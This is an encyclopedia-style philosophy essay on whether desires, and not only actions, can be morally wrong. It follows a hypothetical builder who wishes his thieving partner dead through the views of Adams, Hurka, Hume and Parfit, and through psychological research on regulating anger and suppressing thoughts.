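# Can a desire be wrong, or only acting on it? The moral assessment of desires and of actions

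## Desires, emotions, actions and the kinds of moral verdict

The moral assessment of desires concerns whether a person can be at fault for wanting something, apart from anything she does to get it, and what sort of fault that would be. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus warns that judgment awaits both the murderer and anyone who is angry with his brother without cause. Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, begins from that passage and defends it, arguing that unjust anger is a moral fault even though nobody chooses to be angry in the way people choose to sit or stand. He grants that the opposing principle, that people answer only for what they voluntarily do or fail to do, has very wide support. He also limits his claim to blame, since he thinks it wrong for the state to punish anyone merely for an emotion or an attitude.

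The stages between wanting and doing are easier to see in a single case. Doyle has run a building firm with his friend Pike for twelve years. While going through the accounts, he discovers that Pike has been moving the firm's money into his own account, and that most of it is gone. Doyle wants to kill him.

The story can go several ways from here. The wish may frighten Doyle a little and pass within minutes, and in the morning he rings a solicitor. Or he may dwell on it for weeks, enjoying the picture of Pike dead without deciding anything. Or he may plan, finding out which way Pike walks home on Thursdays and borrowing a shotgun. He may then try to shoot Pike and miss, or he may kill him.

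### Wanting, feeling, intending and doing

In every version Doyle has a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it. Someone who craves a mango still wants one even if she has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. In this sense Doyle wants Pike dead on the night when the wish passes, even though he takes no step towards it.

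Other theories centre instead on the pleasure a person takes in the thought of the thing, or on the thing's appearing good to her. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of something keeps coming back in a favourable light, which fits Doyle's weeks of dwelling. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, report that most philosophers since Hume have taken desire to be essentially a motivation, while the view of desire as a positive evaluation goes back at least to Aristotle. The choice between these views matters for the moral question but does not settle it. If Doyle's wish is only a push towards action, it is natural to judge it by what it may cause. If wanting Pike dead involves seeing his death as in some way good, the wish contains something like an opinion about Pike, and people criticise each other's opinions.

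A desire is instrumental when a person wants something as a means to something else. Doyle's desire for Pike's death would be instrumental if the partnership agreement gave him the whole firm when Pike died and he cared only about the firm. A desire is intrinsic when a person wants something for its own sake, even if they also want it for other reasons. A man who wants to kill someone to get even sees the killing itself as getting even, rather than as a step towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a realizer desire, because its object would count as an instance of something the person wants for its own sake. Many desires for revenge probably have this form, so it can be hard to say whether an avenger wants the death for its own sake.

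People also keep desires when they aren't feeling them. While Doyle is thinking about bricks, his wish for Pike's death is a standing desire. When he lies awake picturing Pike dead, the desire is occurrent, meaning that it is then playing some part in his mind.

Doyle is also angry, and anger is an emotion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that theorists mostly agree on what emotions are typically like but disagree about what they are. A typical episode combines several components, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates with a hiker who meets a bear. Doyle's would be an appraisal of what Pike has done, a racing heart, an unpleasant feeling, a set jaw, an urge to strike, and an inability to attend to anything else. The appraisal matters most for moral purposes. On the dominant view, each kind of emotion represents its object as having a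 particular property, so fear represents a danger, sadness a loss, and anger a slight. Anger and the wish to kill can exist without each other. Most furious people do not want anybody dead, and a nephew may want his rich aunt dead without being angry with her.

An intention is also different from a desire, however strong. Doyle might want Pike dead more than he wants anything else and still not intend to do anything about it. On Michael Bratman's account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intending involves a commitment to act. A person tends to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and works out how to carry it out. Doyle imagines what the killing would be like while he is dwelling on it, but once he is planning it he works out where to get a gun. Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. It is not irrational for Doyle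 to want Pike dead and also want him alive to pay the money back, but on Bratman's view it would be irrational to intend both, knowing that he cannot have both.

Someone can intend to do something before taking any step towards it, as when she intends to review a book she has not yet opened. Doyle might make up his mind on Monday and have done nothing by Tuesday. Preparing to do something also differs from beginning to do it. Borrowing the shotgun is preparation, just as buying flour and eggs is preparation for baking a cake. Turning on the oven a week later is a start on the baking.

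On a definition that comes from Donald Davidson, an action is something a person does that is intentional under some description. If Doyle shoots at Pike but misses and breaks a window, he does not break the window intentionally. Breaking it is still his action, because the same event is also his firing at Pike, which he meant to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, people commonly act for a goal they have adopted after weighing their options. But Doyle could hit Pike with a spanner the moment he understood the accounts, without any plan. He could also kill him two years later, long after his anger had gone. The versions of the story are separate possibilities, and a killer need not have passed through all the earlier ones.

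### Five verdicts

People call desires, feelings and deeds "wrong" and may mean any of several criticisms by it. Five of them need separate names.

A state of mind is *bad* if it would be better for it not to exist, either in itself or because of what it leads to. An emotion or desire is *unfitting* if its object lacks the features that the attitude presents it as having. Suppose an interviewer insults an applicant, who gets angry and loses the job as a result. His anger was bad for him but fitting, because he had been insulted. Amusement at a sexist joke may also be fitting, because the joke is funny, but still morally objectionable.

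Fear of flying is unfitting, given how rarely planes crash. It is not *vicious*, because it does not show a bad moral character.

A woman hears that a friend has failed an exam and feels slightly pleased, though she says all the right things. Her pleasure shows something mean in her, but it is less clear whether it is *wrong*, in the sense of contrary to a moral duty. Her conduct was faultless, so if duties govern only conduct, she has broken none. Philosophers who believe in duties about what to feel could say that she has broken one.

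Finally, a person is *blameworthy* if she deserves resentment, reproach or guilt. Suppose a man has promised to keep his sister's pregnancy secret. A cousin convinces him that his sister has announced it, and he congratulates her in front of their parents. He has broken his promise, which is wrong, but few people would blame him, because he had good reason to think the secret was out.

These verdicts differ in kind as well as in severity. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, argues that evaluative verdicts (good and bad), deontic verdicts (required and forbidden) and verdicts of fittingness belong to separate families, each with its own logic. Badness, for example, is the opposite of goodness, not just its absence, so many things are neither good nor bad. Unfittingness, according to Berker (2024), in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, is only the absence of fittingness.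 Doyle's anger may therefore do no good and still not be bad. But if Pike never took the money, the anger is not fitting, and that is enough to make it unfitting.

Berker places "blameworthy" in the family of the fitting, so asking whether Doyle is blameworthy means asking whether somebody else's resentment towards him would be fitting. Whether Doyle's own anger is fitting is a different question, about Pike and what he did.

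Philosophers disagree about how far judging a person vicious differs from blaming him. Lawrence Blum, whose position Adams discusses, thinks we may criticise a person for racist feelings and think poorly of him for having them, but not blame him, because the feelings are not voluntary. Adams replies that thinking poorly of someone's motives is already a form of unspoken blame. He allows that the disagreement may be more than verbal, since it bears on how we should treat people.

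A moral verdict on an act does not necessarily apply to the desire to do it. Adams imagines someone who wakes up wanting to go to the beach on a day when she has a duty to go to work. It would be wrong for her to go to the beach, but her desire to go is merely inconvenient.

### Control and the puzzle about blame

Doyle did not choose to want Pike dead. How much that matters depends on what kind of control blame requires.

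Adams defines the things in my *direct voluntary control* as those I would do right away if, and only if, I fully tried, chose or meant to do them. Standing up meets this definition for most people, but not for a paralysed woman, who may try as hard as she can and still not move. The word "fully" accounts for weakness of will. A soldier who runs despite his resolve to stay did not fully try to stay at the crucial moment, so staying was within his control.

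Desires fail the test for two reasons. Wanting is not a kind of trying, because I can want to do something and still not try to do it. People can also rarely start or stop a desire immediately by choosing to. Doyle cannot stop wishing at will the way he can put down the ledger. Adams considers someone who can make himself angry at once just by thinking about his job. Even this person lacks direct control over his anger, because thinking about his job would make him angry whether he meant it to or not.

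*Indirect control* is influence over a state of mind through other voluntary steps, including earlier ones. Adams mentions practising the behaviour that goes with better feelings, seeing a counsellor and, for believers, prayer. Doyle could stop rereading the bank statements and stay away from Pike's street. Such steps often help, but none is guaranteed to work.

Lack of control seems to matter morally because of the principle that "ought" implies "can". In *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) define it as the claim that, for any agent and any act, if the agent ought to do the act, then the agent can do it. Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit accept the principle, but Henne and colleagues reject it. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version in which "can" means having both the ability and the opportunity. On this version,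 a strong swimmer who is miles from the lake where a child is drowning has no obligation to save the child, because the swimmer has the ability but not the opportunity.

Both formulations are about duties to act. Stretched to cover desires, the principle would mean that Doyle has no duty to be free of his wish unless he can be free of it. That would still leave open whether the wish is vicious, and even whether he is to blame for it. Getting from a lack of control to a lack of blame takes a principle about blame, and this principle produces a puzzle when it stands beside two other things that many people believe:

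1. People are to blame for some of their desires.
2. People are to blame only for what they control.
3. People do not control their desires.

At least one of these claims must be false, though each is plausible. Adams says that if I am furious with you for no good reason but hold my tongue, my restraint does me credit but the anger is still a fault in me. It is easy to say the same of a cruel wish. Yet nobody blames a person for having no ear for music, and the obvious explanation is that she cannot help it. Doyle did not choose to have his wish either.

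The puzzle works only if "control" means the same thing throughout. *Responsibility for Attitudes, Object-Given Reasons, and Blame* (Schmidt 2020) discusses a parallel set of claims about beliefs, emotions and desires, and points out that people obviously control these attitudes indirectly, by meditating, investigating and thinking things over. So the claim that people do not control their desires must be about direct control. But if blame also requires direct control, the requirement looks too strong, even apart from desires. A man who carelessly falls off a roof and breaks his leg had no direct control over the break, but it is still his fault.

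Some philosophers give up the claim that people are to blame for some of their desires. They confine blame to conduct, so a motive counts against a person only once he has consented to it by acting on it. Blum also gives up the claim but still allows criticism of people for such desires. On either view, Doyle is not to blame on the night the wish passes, whatever we may think of him.

Other philosophers deny that desires are beyond our control, because we can control them indirectly. Adams judged in 1985 that this was probably the most common view among philosophers interested in the subject. Volitionists, who hold people responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen, can accept it. On their view, Doyle may be to blame for his wish if he spent years nursing his grudges and could have foreseen where that would lead, but not if none of his choices led to it. Medieval philosophers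 had earlier denied that desires are beyond our control on different grounds. They counted love and hate as acts of the will, and in that sense voluntary, though this did not mean that anyone could start or stop them by trying.

Adams and Schmidt hold that people can be blamed for desires they do not control. Attributionists agree, because they hold people responsible for whatever expresses their own judgements or values, whether or not they chose it. On their view, Doyle can be blamed for his wish, even though he could not have stopped it from coming, if it expresses how little he thinks Pike's life is worth.

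## What makes a desire good or bad

Criticising Doyle's wish requires a standard, and Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason does not supply one. On his view, a belief can be true or false because it represents the world, but passions, including desires, represent nothing. A man's anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than his thirst or his height does. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that won't work, but he put the mistake in the belief. If Pike had never touched the money, Doyle would be wrong about Pike, but for Hume the wish in itself would still not be contrary to reason.

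Hume still thought desires were open to moral criticism. In his view, people approve and disapprove by feeling rather than reasoning, and when they praise an act they are praising the motive behind it. So he could call Doyle's wish vicious without calling it irrational.

The usual reply to Hume is that desires have objects, which set a standard for them. Unlike a man's height, Doyle's wish is about something, namely Pike's death. Franz Brentano argued in 1889 that love and hatred can be correct or incorrect, much as beliefs can. On his view, it is correct to love what is good and incorrect to love what is bad. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, notes that even philosophers who think goodness cannot be analysed usually agree that the good is what it is correct to love. A desire can meet or fail to meet this standard without describing how the world is, just as anger can be fitting or unfitting.

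The reply works only if Pike's death is bad whatever Doyle wants, and some theories of value leave little room for mistaken desires. On a desire theory, whatever a person wants is good for her. Hurka points out that such a theory treats people's most basic desires as the source of value in other things, and not as good or evil themselves. Pike's death would still be bad for Pike, who wants to live, but it might be good for Doyle, and he would not be mistaken in wanting it. Hedonism, on which only pleasure is good and only pain is evil, has the odder implication that a torturer who enjoys his victim's pain makes the situation better than one who feels nothing. People who cannot believe this usually think that sadism is bad in itself because of what the sadist takes pleasure in.

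### Judging a desire by its object

Adams contrasts the case of the woman who wants to go to the beach on a working day with a second, opposite case. Her desire is innocent because going to the beach is not wrong in itself and only happens to conflict with her duty that day.

In the other case, a man wants to inflict violence on people and becomes an executioner so that he can. If capital punishment is right, he does nothing wrong when he carries out a death sentence, but his desire is still reprehensible. Adams explains the contrast by what each person wants. It is generally blameworthy to want, for its own sake, something intrinsically morally bad, such as another person's suffering, but not generally wrong to want something that is only accidentally bad. He adds that the two people are equally responsible for their desires, so a difference in control does not explain the contrast.

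| | Acting on the desire is right | Acting on the desire is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The desire is innocent** | Wanting to go to the beach on a day off | Wanting to go to the beach when duty calls |
| **The desire is bad** | Wanting to be an executioner out of a taste for violence | Doyle's wanting to kill Pike |

A desire can be good or bad whether the act is right or wrong, so knowing whether the act is right does not settle whether the desire is good. The two judgments usually agree, which may be why people treat them as one.

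Adams's principle covers only what a person wants for its own sake, and he leaves open that desires can be bad on other grounds. He needs to, because there is clearly something wrong with a nephew who wants his rich aunt dead purely for the inheritance. The nephew would be just as happy if she gave him the money and went on living. What he wants for its own sake is a comfortable life, which is innocent enough.

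### Hurka's theory

Thomas Hurka developed the object test into a general theory in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) and restated it in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010). He starts from a list of things that are good or evil regardless of anyone's attitude to them. Pleasure and knowledge, for instance, are good, and pain and false belief are evil.

In Hurka's sense, to love something is to desire it, pursue it or take pleasure in it for its own sake. To hate something is to want it gone, to work against it or to be pained by it. Write V(x) for the value of x, which is positive if x is good and negative if x is evil. Write L(x) for loving x and H(x) for hating x. There are four rules:

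- If V(x) > 0, then V(L(x)) > 0. Loving a good is good, as in benevolence.
- If V(x) < 0, then V(L(x)) < 0. Loving an evil is evil, as in malice.
- If V(x) > 0, then V(H(x)) < 0. Hating a good is evil, as in envy of somebody's happiness.
- If V(x) < 0, then V(H(x)) > 0. Hating an evil is good, as in compassion.

*The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* (Hiller, 2012) presents these rules as recursive, meaning that they apply again to their own results. Doyle's wish for Pike's pain is love of an evil, so it is evil. If Doyle is ashamed of the wish, he hates an evil, so his shame is good. If a friend is pleased that Doyle is ashamed, the friend's pleasure is good too.

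Hurka also has a rule about intensity. Ideally a person cares about things in proportion to their value. If i(x) is how strongly she loves or hates x, then for any two things x and y:

i(x) / i(y) = |V(x)| / |V(y)|

Hurka thinks that if one person's pain is five times as intense as another's, an onlooker should be five times as pained by it. He does not think small departures matter much, so someone who is only four times as pained falls slightly short of virtue but has no vice. However, someone who cares more about her own mild pleasure than about other people's vastly greater pleasure is selfish, which is a vice.

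The same reasoning applies to indifference. Hurka imagines a soldier who helps to liberate a concentration camp and is about as upset as he would be by a friend's hangnail. He hates what he sees, but so feebly that his attitude is evil rather than good. In *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001), Hurka separates pure vices such as malice from vices of indifference such as callousness and vices of disproportion such as selfishness. These distinctions also cover the nephew, who is not malicious, since he does not love his aunt's death for its own sake, but who gives her life almost no weight against his own comfort.

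The last rule compares an attitude with its object. If A(x) is any attitude to x, whether love or hatred, then:

|V(A(x))| < |V(x)|

Hurka holds that an attitude is always less good or less evil than its object. His main argument is that if compassion for someone's pain were as good as the pain is evil, a world with both would be no worse than a world with neither, which he thinks is plainly false. Some philosophers have ranked virtue far higher. W. D. Ross held that it is infinitely more valuable than pleasure. Hurka objects that a virtuous person in unending agony would then have an overwhelmingly good life. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the Aristotelian view that the value of virtue is different in kind from the value of states of affairs, and in some sense greater.

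### An example with numbers

To show how such comparisons might work, Hurka supposes that an attitude can have at most half the value of its object. If a pain of Pike's would have a value of −10, and Doyle wants Pike to suffer it, for its own sake, as strongly as anyone could, then Doyle's desire has a value of −5. Any shame he feels about the desire can have a value of at most +2.5, half the size of the desire's.

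| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Pike suffers the pain by accident and nobody wanted it | −10 |
| Doyle wants Pike to suffer, and Pike does not | −5 |
| Doyle wants Pike to suffer, is deeply ashamed, and Pike does not | −5 + 2.5 = −2.5 |
| Doyle wants Pike to suffer and inflicts the pain | −10 − 5 = −15 |

For simplicity, the last line treats wanting to inflict pain and inflicting it as a single attitude. The wish is bad even if nothing comes of it, but less bad than the pain would be, and inflicting the pain is worse than either. Shame makes things better, but not as good as if Doyle had never had the wish.

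These figures measure how good or bad a situation is, not whether an act is right. For a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, an act is right if it produces the best outcome available, while a desire is virtuous or vicious because of what it is a desire for. The moral assessment of an act can therefore differ from that of the desire behind it, as it does for Adams's executioner. Hurka borrows Sidgwick's example of a prosecutor who goes after a guilty man out of personal spite. The prosecution may be right, since it prevents crime, but the motive is vicious. Another prosecutor sincerely wants to protect the public and has good evidence against a defendant who is in fact innocent. Her motive is virtuous, but her act is wrong because of its actual effects.

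Hurka's theory applies directly to a passing desire. Followers of Aristotle think of virtues and vices mainly as settled traits, and call a particular desire vicious only if it comes from such a trait. On their view, if Doyle is a gentle man who never wished anyone dead before that night, his wish may not be vicious. Hurka thinks that virtue and vice belong first to momentary states, and that a trait is just a tendency to be in such states. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, object that virtues are more than attitudes, because an honest person also reasons in characteristic ways and notices when honesty is at issue. That is a good reason to doubt that Hurka has fully explained honesty, but it is less of a problem for his account of desires, because desires are attitudes.

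### Three difficulties

Malicious pleasure is more awkward for Hurka than a malicious wish, because pleasure is on his list of goods. If Doyle enjoyed seeing Pike in pain, his enjoyment would be good as pleasure and evil as malice, and usually evil on balance. Many people would rather say that nothing about it is good. Hurka argues that this view is circular. To decide whether a pleasure is good, they would first have to know whether its object is evil, but that object may itself be someone's attitude to another pleasure.

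Hiller breaks the circle by changing the starting list. The new list includes pleasures that are not about anything, such as the taste of chocolate, and pleasures in things that are neither good nor evil, but no pleasure in someone else's pleasure or pain. Suppose Ann enjoys her chocolate, Ben is pained by envy of her, and Carl is delighted that Ben is pained. Ann's pleasure is good because it is on the list. Ben's envy is therefore evil, and so Carl's delight is evil too. This seems to work, and it lets someone who judges attitudes by their objects treat Doyle's enjoyment as simply bad.

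A person can also be mistaken about whether something is good. In *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue*, Hurka (1997) considers a Nazi who pursues the extermination of the Jews because he believes it to be good. Hurka accepts that this pursuit could, in some imaginable circumstances, be intrinsically good, though its effects would be enormously evil. The Nazi would have to act mainly from his belief and not from hatred, and he could not have formed the belief through rationalisation or indifference. He might have learned it as a child from parents he had reason to trust, and never have met any Jews. Hurka doubts that any actual Nazi met these conditions. His conclusion is still hard to accept, and someone who thinks that a desire for mass murder is evil however it arose will want a stricter test of a desire's object than Hurka's.

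The rule that an attitude always matters less than its object gives implausible results when someone strongly and maliciously desires a trivial harm. Suppose a man has longed intensely for thirty years for his brother-in-law to stub his toe. If a stubbed toe has a value of −1, and an attitude can have at most half the value of its object, his longing can never be worse than −0.5, which makes thirty years of spite less bad than one stubbed toe.

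Hurka welcomes one such result, that intense pleasure in very slight distress can be good on balance, as when someone laughs hard at a television comedian's mildly unkind joke. This is easy to accept about the joke, but not about the man who longs for his brother-in-law to stub a toe. Hurka could reply that nobody with such a longing wants only a stubbed toe, and that the man probably wants his brother-in-law to be miserable, which is a much greater evil. Hurka also holds that a combination of attitudes can be evil beyond any evil in the separate attitudes, so he can count it as a further evil that the man cares so much about a toe and so little about everything else.

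Both replies help, but they don't show that the rule is true of malice. The argument from compassion depends on compassion being good and pain being evil, so that enough compassion would make up for the pain. Malice and pain are both evil, so neither could make up for the other. If the rule were false for malice, an idle wish for a harm could be worse than the harm itself, which is hard to believe about agony but quite easy to believe about a stubbed toe. The rule looks secure for compassion and shame, and reasonable for wishes as serious as Doyle's, but Hurka may have made it too general.

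### Judging a desire by its effects

Jeremy Bentham thought that a motive is good or bad only because of the pleasure or pain it tends to produce. Adams (1976) states this idea most clearly in *Motive Utilitarianism*. Motive utilitarianism is the theory that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it does more for human happiness. Act utilitarianism applies the same standard to acts. Adams shows that the best motives need not be the ones that lead to the best acts.

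Jack loves art and is visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time. He is so excited that he stays all day instead of just the morning, and looks at everything, including the carvings on the choir screen, which he doesn't enjoy much and won't remember well. Because of this he will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and struggle to find a bed. He knows that he would be better off leaving, but he cares more about seeing the whole cathedral than about maximising utility. Some made-up figures show the structure of the case:

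| What Jack is like and what he does | Enjoyment | Cost of staying late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engrossed, and stays too long | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Engrossed, and leaves in good time | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Anxious to maximise utility, and leaves in good time | 8 | 0 | 8 |

By act-utilitarian standards Jack acts wrongly, because he could leave if he wanted to, and total utility would then be 20 rather than 15. But his motivation is right by motive-utilitarian standards, because if he had cared enough about utility to leave, he would have enjoyed the day much less. This extra enjoyment does not justify looking at the choir screen, because his enthusiasm produced both the enjoyment and the looking.

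This depends on a claim about psychology. Adams doubts that Jack could have had the whole 20 by being more concerned about utility while still being just as thrilled by the cathedral. He thinks, as Sidgwick did, that being anxious to get as much happiness as possible out of life gets in the way of enjoying it. It wouldn't help either if Jack wanted each particular thing exactly as much as its utility deserved, because a stronger desire to set off early would have spoiled the visit in the same way.

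An act utilitarian might answer that motive utilitarianism is only advice about acts, namely to cultivate useful motives. Adams replies that it is a theory about which motives to have, not which to try to have. In his example, Martha is a scrupulous utilitarian who always does what is best. She has tried many times to develop enthusiasms, which would make her and her friends happier, but has failed. Mary has always had them without trying. Martha's acts could not have been better, yet by motive-utilitarian standards there is reason to think she has lived less well than Mary. People who find this unfair to Martha, and think her conscientiousness better than Mary's more useful motives, are reluctant to judge motives by their effects alone.

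### Blameless wrongdoing

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses the term "blameless wrongdoing" for wrong acts that come from the best motives a person could have. His example is Clare, who can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves the child. On a consequentialist view her act is wrong, because she could have done more good. But her love belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have, since so much of people's happiness comes from loving particular people. It would have been wrong for her to make herself love her child less. Parfit concludes that Clare acts wrongly but is not to blame for it.

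The case is part of Parfit's argument about self-defeating theories. As Adams (1989) explains in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well because they are trying to follow it, or because they are disposed to. Consequentialism may be such a theory, because a world of people who cared only about producing the best outcome might be less happy. This shows that the motives consequentialists should want people to have are not always those that would produce the best acts, but Parfit does not think it makes consequentialism false.

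Adams is less comfortable with the split. Moral obligations are supposed to be serious, and he thinks it is hard to take one seriously if it is morally better not even to try to meet it. He prefers to drop the trivial obligations. His view, which he calls conscience utilitarianism, is that an act is a duty only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it, and such a conscience would not trouble Jack at the choir screen. When the stakes are high, Adams thinks the conflict may be real, because it may sometimes be best to be unable to sacrifice a friend's happiness even for an important duty. A person like this who failed in the duty ought to feel guilty, but if she had been able to do it, she would have had a motive to be ashamed of. Adams describes her as disgraced either way, whereas Parfit would excuse her.

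### Where the two tests disagree

Whether a desire has a bad object is a separate question from whether it has bad effects, and the answers often differ. Adams gives the examples of an industrialist's greed and a general's bloodthirstiness, which may sometimes do more good than kinder motives would, perhaps even predictably. If only effects matter, the general's desire to kill is the better motive in those cases. Adams thinks it is still the worse one, and it is hard to disagree.

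A motive utilitarian can try to avoid this result by judging kinds of motive rather than single instances. Bloodthirstiness usually does harm, so it is a bad kind of motive even when it is useful. But every desire belongs to many kinds. Adams gives the example of a woman's desire to protect a man who is her husband, the head of her government and a betrayer of the public trust. Her desire is both a desire to protect one's husband, which is usually useful, and a desire to protect a traitor, which usually is not. Doyle's wish is a desire for revenge on a thief. It is also a desire to kill, a kind that has done enormous harm, although desires to kill that are gone by morning, as his was, have done very little.

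The tests also give different results for desires with good objects. Hurka points out that a child raised to be compassionate in an unjust world may be less happy than a callous one, because suffering that the callous child would ignore will sadden her. Her compassion is good in itself even if it makes her life worse. By contrast, Clare's love is among the most useful motives she could have, but if people ought to care about everyone's good in strict proportion, she cares too much about her child and too little about the stranger.

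Hurka can accept both kinds of assessment because he distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good as a means. The general's bloodthirstiness can be evil in itself and useful to his country. Bentham cannot accept both, because he held that a motive is good or bad only because of its effects. Adams rejects that claim, but he thinks that tending to promote happiness is a great advantage in a motive, though not always the decisive one.

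Whether we judge a desire by its effects or by its object matters most when it has hardly any effects. Suppose Doyle's wish for a man's death passes in a night, and that it keeps him awake but makes him no more likely to hurt anyone. The wish is only slightly bad if we judge it by its effects, since losing a night's sleep is a minor harm. But if we judge it by its object, it is bad because it is a wish for a man's death, and it would have been just as bad if Doyle had slept soundly.

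## How far people control their desires, and blame traced to earlier choices

On the night he discovers the theft, Doyle might try to get rid of his wish, but trying rarely ends a desire at once. Adams points out that people can also fail to produce a feeling they think they should have. Someone who thinks his dignity requires him to be angry may be unable to feel angry. A person who has learned to turn his attention away whenever he feels angry may still have unconscious anger that affects him deeply.

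Adams contrasts this with paralysis. A paralysed man lacks a power that people normally have, but people cannot normally end a desire by deciding to. If Doyle's lack of direct control excused him, it would excuse almost everyone for almost every desire.

Adams also doubts that people would be better off with such a power. One reason is that it might make feelings insincere. If a man could switch on delight at his wife's present because it was her birthday, she might reasonably wonder whether he liked it. His more developed reason is that people's impulses are often better than their principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. If Huck could have switched off any feeling that his conscience condemned, he would have turned Jim in.

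Plato compared the soul to a city ruled by reason. Adams uses this comparison but prefers a soul with divided powers, like the American system of government, in which courts and states can resist a president. He thinks that people whose feelings could not resist their judgement would be easily drawn into fanaticism. A power that worked only on bad desires would still be convenient for Doyle, but he could use it only on desires he believed to be bad, and Huck believed his sympathy was bad.

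### Changing a desire indirectly

Philosophers have discussed indirect control most fully in connection with love. Ferracioli's *The State's Duty to Ensure Children Are Loved* describes a sceptic who argues that parents cannot have a duty to love their children, because love is not usually under voluntary control. S. Matthew Liao answered this kind of argument in "The Idea of a Duty to Love" (2006) by describing several ways people can bring about emotions. Through internal control, a person gives herself reasons to feel something, or examines why she feels as she does. Through external control, she puts herself in situations that tend to produce the feeling. Through cultivation, she trains her emotional capacities over months or years, so that the feeling comes more readily when called for.

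None of these methods works at will, but Doyle could use all of them against his wish.

For internal control, he could reinterpret the theft, perhaps by telling himself that Pike had debts and was desperate, or distance himself by picturing it as a stranger would. *Unpacking reappraisal*, a 2023 review, found that both techniques reduced the negative feelings people reported. Webb, Miles and Sheeran compared these and other methods in a 2012 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. Penn State's textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* gives their main results. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive one means the method worked as intended.

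| Method | Feelings people reported | Bodily measures | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting the situation | 0.45 | No reliable effect | 0.55 |
| Directing attention | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Controlling the response, for example by hiding it | No reliable effect | −0.19 | 0.90 |

People who controlled their response changed their behaviour a great deal but did not reliably change how they felt. Doyle could probably keep his voice steady if Pike telephoned, but still hate him just as much. Reinterpretation changed feelings moderately. The overall result for attention understates the benefit of distraction, because it combines distraction, which helped a little, with deliberately concentrating on the feeling, which made things slightly worse.

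Reinterpretation is also limited by what the evidence allows, and the figures don't measure this limit. If Doyle has seen photographs of Pike's new boat, he would have to deceive himself to believe that Pike was desperate, and his anger would have been the more accurate response.

External control for Doyle would mostly mean avoiding whatever sets him off, such as the accounts and Pike himself. He could also try to calm his body. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that lower arousal, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who did them ended up less angry or aggressive than about 74 per cent of people who did not. The effect held for students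 and non-students, offenders and non-offenders, and in both laboratory and everyday settings. Activities that raise arousal, such as jogging and hitting a punchbag, had an average effect of almost zero (0.02).

These studies measured anger, aggression and negative feeling, but not whether people still wanted what they had wanted while angry. Doyle could breathe deeply until his heart stopped racing and still want Pike dead. Calming down probably has some effect on a wish that came with a burst of anger, but the studies do not show how large that effect is.

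Cultivation is slower. Adams warns that going through the motions of better behaviour isn't enough, because counsellors can do little for a client who does not want to change. Someone with no wish to be less vengeful cannot produce that wish at will, so even indirect control depends partly on desires people already happen to have.

### Trying not to think about it

Doyle's obvious option is to try to put Pike's death out of his mind. For a long time many psychologists thought this would make matters worse, largely because of an experiment in which people were told not to think about a white bear.

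In 1987, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, had 34 students speak their thoughts into a tape recorder for five minutes at a time. Half first tried not to think of a white bear and then tried to think of one. The other half did the reverse. All rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind, and the researchers counted the rings and the times the students mentioned it.

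Students who were trying not to think of a bear still thought of it more than once a minute. When they were later free to think of it, they rang a bell or mentioned the bear about 22 times, compared with about 16 times for students who had been thinking of it from the start. Wegner and colleagues called this a rebound. In a second experiment, the rebound was weaker when they gave people one particular thing to think about instead.

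Wegner later explained such results with two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about and takes effort. The other checks whether the unwanted thought has come back and takes almost no effort. When a person is tired or busy, the search falters but the checking continues, so the thought comes to mind easily.

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) pooled the early experiments and found a small to moderate rebound. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies and separated people who had nothing else to do from people who were also doing something demanding, such as memorising a string of digits or putting up with pain. They compared people who were suppressing a thought with people who were deliberately concentrating on it:

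| When researchers measured the thought | Difference between suppressing and concentrating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| During suppression, with nothing else to do | −1.38 (less of the thought) |
| During suppression, with a demanding task | +0.34 (more of the thought) |
| Afterwards | +0.19 (more of the thought) |

The last figure was no longer reliably different from zero after Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Niczyporuk reviewed this and other research in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025), and concluded that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively and that nobody has convincingly shown that suppression backfires. Part of her evidence comes from a different kind of experiment, in which people learn pairs of words and then see the first word of a pair while trying not to think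 of the second. They later remember the suppressed words less well than words they were not asked to suppress.

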